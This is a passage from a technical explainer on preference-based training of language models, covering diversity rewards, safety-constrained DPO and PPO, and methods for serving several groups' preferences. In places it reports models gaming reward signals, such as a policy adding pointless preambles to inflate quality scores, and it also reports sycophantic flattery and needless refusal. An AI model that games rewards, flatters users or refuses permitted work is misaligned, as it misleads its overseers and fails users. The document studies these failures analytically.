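| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely responses | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |

GRPO removed 61% of the distinct answers, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. As with the Olmo stories, the loss of variety was in the ideas more than the wording. DARLING kept the starting model's variety and had the highest quality scores, perhaps because a more varied policy tries more approaches during training. In a 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO lowered it to 2.31.

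One of the paper's examples suggests that DARLING training can have the side effect of making a model ignore part of an instruction. A user asks for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four answers, but gives reasons every time.

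Diversified GRPO carries the idea behind Diversified DPO over to online training. Albalak and colleagues define its reward as

$$r_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y_i) - T}{\tau}\right) \times D_i$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $D_i$ is the response's average embedding distance from the rest of its group, $T$ is a quality threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the reward rises around it. An odd but incoherent poem scores well below $T$ and earns almost nothing.

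Albalak and colleagues compared Diversified GRPO and DARLING with their own method, creative priming, in which a separate model learns to write a short piece of guidance for each prompt and a frozen model writes the response. With 64 responses per prompt, creative priming produced an average of 22.8 that were good, distinct and far from the usual answers, while the two direct methods produced 16.4 and 7.6. The comparison probably favours priming, because its full reward includes distance from the usual answers and the rewards of the other two don't. Stronger evidence comes from four commercial models that played no part in training. With the same guidance, they produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses, with slightly higher quality.

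Rewards for variety can be exploited like any others. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one policy to write in several numbered modes. A response receives the diversity reward only if it exceeds a quality threshold for its prompt. This is meant to prevent tricks such as switching languages. But the quality model favoured long answers, and one policy learned to add pointless preambles. Deleting them raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30.

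### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

A more direct remedy changes the objective. With the separate coefficients that Slocum and colleagues use for variety and for closeness to the reference model, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The last term rewards text that the reference model considers likely. With α equal to β, this is the ordinary objective. The method, Soft Preference Learning, also has an offline version with the loss

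$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For the divided crowd with β at 0.1 and an even reference model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of rhymed poems from 98% to 88%.

Developers more often raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution over each next token. This soon damages long texts. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 300-token stories with no nonsensical tokens falls from 74% to 5%. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the most likely response stays the most likely.

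Slocum and colleagues compare the methods using two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but broke down into non-words. With α set to twice β, Soft Preference Learning increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

Entropy rises when probability is spread over more responses, even if they are near-copies. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore add a term that penalises putting probability on similar responses. They prove that this gives a stable mixture of responses, provided that the developer has a suitable measure of similarity. For poems, the developer would have to decide, for example, whether two free-verse pieces about rain count as the same idea.

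Most of these methods redistribute probability among texts that the starting model can already write. That still leaves plenty of room for variety in poetry, because there are thousands of rhymes that Matthews and Hamilton's models seldom used. But the model may first need new examples of styles it barely knows. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) provides them through further pre-training on a varied collection of creative writing before reinforcement learning.

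## What does each method do to safety?

A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but helps nobody, so safety training has to teach it which requests to refuse. People disagree about which ones those are. In a 2024 comparison on the same dataset, PPO gave safer and more helpful answers than plain DPO. Newer offline losses use separate safety labels and do better than plain DPO, though a model trained online still scored best in one 2025 test. The choice of labels affects safety at least as much as the choice between online and offline training.

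### Why safety strains a single score

Suppose someone asks for a poem in the voice of an arsonist. Ines reads the result as a character study, while Tom thinks it glamorises a crime. They disagree only about this borderline case. Both would want the model to explain how to put out a kitchen fire and to refuse to explain how to burn down a house.

Pooling preference pairs hides the reasons for this disagreement. If 40% of raters vote against the arsonist poem, they may find it dull or dangerous. The reward gap is 0.41 either way, so the optimal policy is the same, even though a developer might accept 40% of raters finding the poem dull but not 40% finding it dangerous.

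Helpfulness and safety can also conflict on a single request. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, point out that the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one, so helpfulness labels can reward harmful answers. Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability and make it refuse harmless questions, which Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the "alignment tax" in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

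Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%, the same as a model that refuses exactly the requests it should. To distinguish the two, a test also needs harmless prompts that look risky.

### PPO and DPO on the SafeRLHF data

Xu and colleagues used the rule from the first section to merge SafeRLHF's helpfulness and safety labels. The rule picks the safer response unless both are safe. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from 2023, which had already been trained to follow instructions on Alpaca, a public set of example answers. In some runs, they also fine-tuned it on the safe responses in SafeRLHF before preference training.

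Two models released with the dataset scored the results, and neither was used in training. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model the dataset's developers trained for safety. Lower harm scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Alpaca) | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
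| Same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Starting from the Alpaca model, DPO raised the share of safe responses by only 14 points and made the answers less helpful. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Alpaca's text and the SafeRLHF responses. Extra fine-tuning of the starting model, which narrows that mismatch, added 16.4 points to DPO's share of safe responses. It also improved helpfulness for both methods, by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

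Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe made DPO both safer and more helpful. The preferred response in such a pair is only the less harmful of the two, but DPO still trains the model to make it relatively more likely. Then removing the pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness from 2.46 to −2.86. Under the merging rule, those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the winner.

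The paper's main comparison is between this last version of DPO and PPO trained from the Alpaca model, and there PPO is far more helpful and slightly safer. The DPO run that kept the pairs with two safe responses was more helpful than that PPO run, scoring 2.46 against 1.69, but only 80.8% of the DPO run's responses were safe. When PPO gets the same extra fine-tuning, it still does better on both measures, scoring 4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% of its responses safe.

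Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety within two rounds, but its helpfulness stayed near −3. Fresh responses therefore closed the safety gap but not the helpfulness gap. Both methods used a learned reward model, so having one can't explain the remaining difference, and Xu and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The same pattern appeared with the older Llama 1, where iterative DPO gave 100% safe responses with a helpfulness of −2.79, and PPO gave 98.6% safe responses with a helpfulness of 0.66.

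PPO's lead was smaller on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons where one label covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. PPO's large lead on SafeRLHF may therefore depend partly on how the researchers built and filtered that training set.

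### A separate limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Beaver's developers proposed in 2023, keeps the two judgements apart. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels, so that a more harmful response has a higher cost $c(x,y)$. PPO then maximises reward under a limit on cost. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write the problem as

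$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le 0$$

A multiplier λ turns the limit into a price, and PPO optimises $r - \lambda c$. After each round, training adjusts the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta \times \text{average cost of current responses}\big)$$

where η is a step size. (Du and colleagues also cap λ from above.) If the policy breaks the limit, the average cost is positive and λ rises. If the policy stays below the limit, λ falls, and helpfulness counts for more again.

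Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the detailed answer scores 2 and the cautious one 1.5. If the average cost is 0.8 and η is 0.1, λ rises to 0.58. Once λ passes 0.67, the cautious answer scores higher. With an ordinary weighted sum, the developer would have to guess the right weight in advance.

A policy that refuses everything can also satisfy the limit. Du and colleagues use a model that refuses harmful questions to illustrate why a safe policy should always exist. The reward model discourages blanket refusal, so the method depends on raters marking needless refusals as unhelpful.

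Du and colleagues assume that an annotator calls a response with cost $c$ unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$, so half of annotators would call a response at the cost limit of zero unsafe. If 40% of annotators think the arsonist poem is unsafe, its cost is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which is within the limit. Tom's objection raises the poem's cost but doesn't block it.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. A stricter version would require every response to have a cost below zero, but Du and colleagues note that this is hard to enforce with neural networks. Under the average limit, safe answers can offset dangerous ones. For example, a response that 90% of annotators call unsafe has a cost of 2.20, and two responses that 25% call unsafe have a cost of −1.10 each, so the three average zero. A developer who reports only the average cost could miss a small share of very harmful answers.

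### Offline losses that use safety labels

SafeDPO brings the separate safety label into DPO without a cost model. Each response carries a label $s$, which is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the aim is to maximise $r - Cs$ with the usual KL penalty. If a share $p$ of people find an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one, Nguyen and colleagues show that the optimal policy writes the two with odds of

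$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{unsafe})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{unsafe})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{safe})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C/\beta}$$

This is the earlier majority formula with a safety factor at the end, and it is just as sharp. With $p$ = 0.8, β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the policy writes the unsafe response 98% of the time when $C$ = 1 and about once in 460 times when $C$ = 2. As $C$ grows without limit, the optimum approaches that of the strict constraint, under which every response must be safe.

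A very large $C$ makes training unstable, so SafeDPO and BSO change the data instead:

- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels so that the safe response wins.
- BSO also drops the pair if both responses are unsafe.

The second step matches the filtering that helped DPO in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. What remains is pairs of two safe responses and pairs where a safe response beats an unsafe one. For the latter, the SafeDPO loss is

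$$-\log \sigma(u - C)$$

where $u$ is the gap in implicit reward. Suppose the policy already favours the safe response with $u$ = 2. Ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.13 there and gives the pair a weight of 0.12. With $C$ = 5, the loss is 3.05 and the weight 0.95. The gradient points in the same direction as before, but training keeps working on the pair for much longer.

SafeDPO's weight can never exceed 1. BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) is a family of losses with the same optimum, and its default version lets the weight keep growing:

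$$\frac{R^{1+a} + R^{-a}}{4}, \qquad R = e^{\,C-u}$$

With $a$ = 0.2, the pair above gets a weight of 9.3 instead of 0.95. A pair with two safe responses has no safety term, so its weight stays at 0.5 when $u$ is zero, as in DPO.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on SafeRLHF. The usual scoring models rated BSO higher than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and so did a DeepSeek-V4 judge for the larger model. The result was sensitive to the settings. For the smaller model, safety and helpfulness balanced best at $C = 30$, and values of 40 or more made the model overcautious without making it less harmful. Raising $a$ to 0.6 made both measures collapse.

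Taken literally, the formula gives a pair with one unsafe response a starting weight of about $10^{15}$ at $C$ = 30. The training setup's cap on gradient size must therefore determine how large the steps are, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the theory behind the loss.

Du and colleagues take another route, in two stages. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, which produces a policy $\pi_r$. They then use that policy's implicit reward in place of a reward model and fit the safety labels. Their loss for the second stage looks complicated, but the reference model cancels out of it. Writing $y_s$ for the safer response and $y_u$ for the less safe one, what is left is

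$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is ordinary DPO on the safety labels, with the helpful model as its reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as its coefficient. A larger weight on harm, $\lambda$, lowers this coefficient, which lets the policy move further from the helpful model towards safety.

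Du and colleagues tested this with fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the resulting models with ones that other teams had released. On the SafeRLHF test prompts, their method with λ at 2 or more did better than SafeDPO and most other offline methods, but worse than Beaver-v3, which was trained online with Safe RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their method did best. Beaver's developers made the scoring models, and Beaver-v3 went through a different training process, so its lead on the SafeRLHF prompts isn't clean evidence that training on fresh responses helps.

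A version that adjusts λ during training did better than the fixed settings with less than an hour of extra work. It was no longer fully offline, because it had to sample responses from the current policy and score them with an existing cost model. Some fresh data also helps in theory, because the proven limits on lost reward and excess cost depend on how well the preference pairs cover the responses that matter. Du and colleagues can remove that dependence only by collecting new preferences during training.

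The safety label in SafeDPO and BSO is either 0 or 1, even when annotators disagree. If one randomly chosen person labels the arsonist poem, there is a 40% chance they will call it unsafe. If they do, the poem loses to any safe response, including a refusal, no matter how much more helpful people found it. With a majority vote, the poem would usually be labeled safe, and the views of the 40% who consider it unsafe would be lost. The cost model at least records that opinion was closely divided.

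### Labels can matter more than the method

Niu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on four tests. The three DPO rows apparently differ in whether training used helpfulness labels, safety labels or a mixture.

| Training | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | SORRY-Bench | HarmfulQA |
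|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 1.9 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.4 | 30.2 | 89.1 | 24.1 |
| DPO, safety labels | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| DPO, mixture | 3.8 | 4.0 | 23.3 | 3.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 14.4 | 6.5 | 44.8 | 4.7 |

With the same loss, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench ranged from 0.1% to 37.4% depending on the labels. Safe RLHF, the online method, left the model more harmful than it was at the start, while DPO on safety labels made it less harmful. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order, but their model started out giving safe answers less than half the time, whereas this one was already safe enough that it had much more room to get worse than to improve. The low harm rate also doesn't measure how helpful the DPO model remained.

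Preference labels can be misleading about safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two standard datasets for pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because "preferred" only meant the safer of the two. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, because raters had often rejected them for being unhelpful. A developer who assumes that preferred means safe and rejected means unsafe in either dataset will train on many pairs where that isn't true.

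The less harmful response still wins in PKU-SafeRLHF, so Kumar and colleagues go too far in describing its labels as effectively inverted. But when both responses are harmful, DPO can learn which is milder without learning to refuse. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. That suits training for refusals, but in the experiments with SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs with two safe responses removed most of what DPO had learned about being helpful.

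### When a good DPO loss hides harmful answers

DPO's loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. This is more dangerous when the preferred response is a refusal than when it is a poem, because the lost probability can go to a harmful answer.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the training pair prefers a polite refusal to a blunt one.

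| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Harmful answer (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.58 |

With β at 0.1, the gap in implicit reward rises from 0 to 0.28 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but its refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 42%.

This can happen because the two refusals share most of their words. When training lowers the probability of the blunt refusal, it also lowers the probability of the openings they share, such as "I can't". The harmful answer opens differently, so it gains the probability that the refusals lose. SafeDPO wouldn't prevent this, because its safety term is zero when both responses in the pair are safe. Online methods have a better chance of correcting it, because they would sample and score the harmful answer.

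When responses are long, DPO can also reduce the loss without teaching the model to refuse. For example, the preferred response might be a 20-token refusal and the rejected one a 300-token harmful answer. DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each response. If training lowers the log probability of each of the last 280 tokens of the harmful answer by 0.1, the implicit reward gap grows by 2.8 at β = 0.1, and the loss drops to 0.06. But the model is still as likely as before to begin the harmful answer.

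*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple remedy, POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training), which cuts both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one before DPO training. In the example, this removes the last 280 tokens, so training can lower the loss only by changing the probabilities of the first 20, which determine whether the model refuses.

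Two models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as the preferred one, were tested on about 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged their answers.

| Model | DPO | DPO with POET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7 billion parameters) | 45.2% safe | 82.1% safe |
| Llama-3-Base (8 billion parameters) | 78.3% safe | 87.3% safe |

Both runs used the same loss and the same offline pairs, so this gain of up to 37 points needed no new responses. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to how early a refusal differs from a compliant answer. But their test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse more requests of every kind would also have scored higher. Truncation also seems less suited to borderline requests, where a good answer may begin like a bad one and differ only in what it leaves out later.

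Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard measure of DPO training, is also a poor guide to what a model will write. Kumar and colleagues trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without built-in safety behaviour. After ordinary DPO, Qwen3-8B ranked 86.1% of held-out pairs correctly but still gave harmful answers to 45.9% of the AdvBench requests.

The proposed remedy, Staged-Competence, keeps the DPO loss and changes the order of the data. It compares the untrained model's answer to each prompt with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair, and counts the pair as easy if the answer is closer to the safe response. Training runs from easy to hard in three stages, and after each stage the current policy becomes the new reference model.

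Averaged over three safety tests and all three models, 23.5% of answers were harmful with ordinary DPO and 9.9% with Staged-Competence. Qwen's accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 86.1% to 88.8%, so most of the safety improvement would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

Poor coverage in the training data explains part of the remaining harm. Kinds of danger that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these rarer kinds, the models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% on the better-covered kinds. Staged-Competence reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, still without new responses. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a PPO model, so their results show how much offline DPO can improve, but not whether it matches online training.

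### Needless refusal

Few of these experiments measured needless refusal directly. Kumar and colleagues measured it with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models trained with ordinary DPO and with Staged-Competence both refused almost none of these harmless prompts, so the fall in harmful answers didn't come from refusing everything that sounded risky.

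That result is encouraging but limited. The models rarely refused at the start, so they could become much more cautious without becoming overcautious. A model with years of safety training might react differently to the same data. Most people would also agree that the XSTest prompts are harmless, but the arsonist poem is harder to judge because Tom may want a refusal that Ines finds needless.

The helpfulness scores in the other experiments are only indirect evidence of excessive refusals. Refusing a reasonable question should lower the average score, but so should a short or clumsy answer. In the work by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO's 99.9% safety and low helpfulness might reflect excessive refusals, but the two scores aren't enough to confirm it.

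Niu and colleagues try to protect general ability while the model learns to be safe. They use an online method based on GRPO and restrict how each update may change the network. First they run ordinary tasks through the starting model and record the inputs $K$ that reach each layer. They then remove from every update Δ the part that would change the layer's output on those inputs, so that

$$\Delta K = 0$$

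Suppose a layer takes two input values and ordinary tasks use only the first. An update of (0.3, 0.4) to its weights becomes (0, 0.4), which leaves the layer's output on ordinary tasks unchanged.

They also drop the KL penalty, arguing that it pulls the policy back towards an unsafe reference model. If the reference model is mostly safe, however, the penalty would pull the policy back towards safe behaviour.

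Niu and colleagues report better safety than existing methods, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Their method needed only 40% of the human-labelled safety data in PKU-SafeRLHF. But the protection mainly covers inputs like those in the recorded sample. The model could still learn to refuse a harmless question about poisons, because such a question may resemble the safety data more than it resembles a mathematics problem.

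### Sycophancy

Besides refusing too much to avoid raters' disapproval, a model can win their approval through sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Suppose a user asks the model for an opinion on a weak poem, and 55% of raters prefer warm praise to honest criticism. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the trained policy praises the poem 88% of the time, by the same majority formula as in the rhyme example.

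In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight on users' ratings can change which response the policy gives more often. Suppose the main reward scores honest criticism 0.5 higher than praise, while users' ratings score praise 0.8 higher. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, honest criticism has the higher combined reward by 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives it 73% of the time. At a weight of 0.75, praise is ahead by 0.1, and the policy gives honest criticism only 27% of the time.

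Offline training doesn't avoid this, because DPO has the same optimum on the same labels. Agreement with the user is probably also a simple pattern that either kind of model could learn from few comparisons.

Sycophancy might grow differently under the two methods, because only online training can reward forms of flattery that are missing from the preference pairs. A fixed dataset also lets developers check, before training, how often the more flattering response won. If it won too often, they can relabel those pairs or have raters judge honesty separately, much as SafeRLHF's raters judged safety separately from helpfulness.

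## Can one model be trained to serve several preferences?

One model can serve people with different preferences if it has a way to identify which ones apply to a request. Without that, training can only change whose preferences go unmet. Each approach in the table works with online or offline training, so the choice between PPO and DPO matters less here than whether the preference pairs record who made each judgment and why.

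| What the method keeps separate | Data it needs | What it costs the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities, such as originality and clarity | A label for each quality | Depends on the weights |
| Groups of people | Labels tagged by rater, or a trained policy for each group | Up to half its preferred responses when two groups conflict directly |
| Range or strength of opinion | Ordinary preference pairs | Some responses that it likes and others strongly dislike |
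| Individuals | Labels tagged by rater, ideally many from each | Little, if the model knows who is asking |
| Nothing, because users say what they want | No record of the user | Nothing |

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Multi-objective RLHF trains a reward model $r_k$ for each quality $k$ and adds their scores, weighted by $w_k$, as a rubric does with its criteria. PPO then optimises the total. Suppose the reward models for originality and clarity score three poems about rain as follows.

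| Poem | Originality | Clarity | Total with 0.3 on originality | Total with 0.5 | Total with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Strange | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ines cares more about clarity and gives originality a weight of 0.3, while Tom gives it 0.7. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three poems equally often, the optimal policy writes the plain poem 79% of the time at Ines's weights and 4% of the time at Tom's. The plain poem ranks first when the weight on originality is below about 0.46, and the strange one ranks first above that, so no single setting gives both people their favourite. A third reader who requires a score of at least 0.5 on each quality would accept only the balanced poem, but no weights rank it first, because one of the other two always scores higher,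 with at least 0.57.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, optimise the same weighted total offline. Their method, MODPO (Multi-Objective DPO), first trains reward models for every quality except one. It then trains the policy on preference pairs labelled for the remaining quality, $k$, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta \;-\; \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\big[r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big]\right)$$

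where Δ is the difference between the two responses' log ratios of policy to reference probability. The sum adjusts for how the two responses compare on the other qualities.

Suppose 67% of raters call the strange poem more original than the plain one, which corresponds to the gap of 0.7 in the table. Ordinary DPO on those labels, with β at 0.1, would multiply the odds of the strange poem by $e^7$, or about 1,100. But the strange poem scores 0.6 lower on clarity, so MODPO with equal weights on originality and clarity multiplies its odds by only $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. Multi-objective RLHF has the same optimum.

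Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 safety examples labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long answers to factual questions. They report that it matched or outperformed multi-objective RLHF with about a third of the computation. However, mistakes in the clarity reward model still carry over into the policy.

Both methods train a separate model for each set of weights. As with a rubric, a developer who releases only one of these models chooses the weights for everyone. Releasing several lets users choose, but before seeing the poems, few people could say whether they want a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 on originality.

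### Separate rewards for separate groups

Weighting separate qualities works best when people agree on which poem is clearer and differ only in how much clarity matters. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues propose in response to their impossibility result for a single reward, divides people into groups instead. It requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, but not that rater's age, country or opinions.

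The method starts with several reward models and finds the groups by repeating two steps:

- For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that rater's choices. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
- Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

A few labels can be enough to identify which preference model fits a person. If one model gives each of Tom's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, then after ten choices the product of the first model's probabilities is 269 times the product of the second's.

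Once the groups are stable, MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy online. At each step, it calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and uses PPO to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, 30 from each of two groups. By the fourth round, the method had put every rater in the right group, although the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance. They repeated this with three different pairs of groups and compared the trained models with ordinary RLHF. The table shows win rates against the starting model, Tülu 2 with 7 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over the three pairs.

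| Training | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Compared with the 10:1 model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points in each pair of groups, without visibly hurting the majority. But its reward models were apparently trained on groups of equal size, so the second row is a fairer comparison, and against it the minority gains only about 4 points. Each test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

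The majority can lose much more when preferences conflict directly. In the divided crowd, ordinary training gave the majority its poem 98% of the time. Max-min training gives the majority its poem 50% of the time if everyone cares equally. This would be true even if only 1% of people disliked rhyme, because max-min training doesn't weight groups by size. Dividing people into finer groups can therefore give a very small group with unusual tastes more influence over what everybody gets.

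Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. Adding −10 to every score in Tom's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it would make his group look worst off at every step. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, remove this ambiguity by measuring each reward as $\beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the implicit reward of a policy $\pi_k$ trained for that preference alone. They prove that the max-min policy is then a weighted product of those separate policies:

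$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ sum to one. MPO (Mixing Preference Optimization) finds them using responses sampled from the reference model, with no further reinforcement learning. The separate policies can be trained with PPO or DPO, provided they share a reference model and β.

Suppose Ines and Tom each have a policy, and both policies sometimes write a half-rhymed poem.

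| Poem | Ines's policy | Tom's policy | Plain average | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Unrhymed | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Half-rhymed | 19% | 19% | 19% | 52% |

Multiplying the probabilities favours poems to which neither policy assigns a low probability. This finds a compromise where one exists, but here it usually gives both people their second choice.

Wang and colleagues used MPO to combine policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, each trained with DPO. With β at 0.5, the mixture beat the starting model in 54.9% of comparisons on helpfulness, 53.1% on harmlessness and 57.1% on humour. The specialised policies scored 56.1%, 54.3% and 62.2% on their own qualities, about 1 to 5 points higher than the mixture. MPO's lowest score, 53.1%, was better than the lowest for MaxMin-RLHF (46.1%) or for Reward Soups (50.0%), which averages the parameters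 of the trained networks. With β at 0.1, all three methods produced models that were worse than the starting model on helpfulness.

The experiment combined qualities, not the preferences of real groups. MPO also has to keep every separate policy in memory, which takes a lot of memory when the models are large or there are many groups.

Offline training can also use groups. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe two methods that do this in *A-IPO*. EM-DPO learns several types of preference from DPO data. GDPO predicts how common each belief is, then generates a response for a given belief. They note that both methods depend on dividing people into suitable groups.

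### When the data don't show who chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that influenced a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's taste or an instruction to judge safety rather than helpfulness. The paper links hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

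Distributional preference learning estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. A wide range may mean that people judge the response differently. Suppose 70% of people rate a poem in an arsonist's voice 0.9 and the rest rate it 0.1, while everyone rates a tamer poem 0.6. Ordinary training favours the arsonist poem because its average is higher, at 0.66. A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike can instead compare the worst fifth of ratings for each poem. These are 0.1 for the arsonist poem and 0.6 for the tamer one, so the developer would train towards the tamer poem. The 70% would then get a poem they rate 0.6 rather than 0.9.

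This needs no rater records, and the resulting reward can be used in PPO or to label new pairs for DPO. However, the range is hard to estimate. A 60–40 vote between two poems could come from wide ranges with a large difference in average utility, or from narrow ranges with a small difference. Comparisons with other poems can help, but careless raters may also make a range look wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the estimates are accurate.

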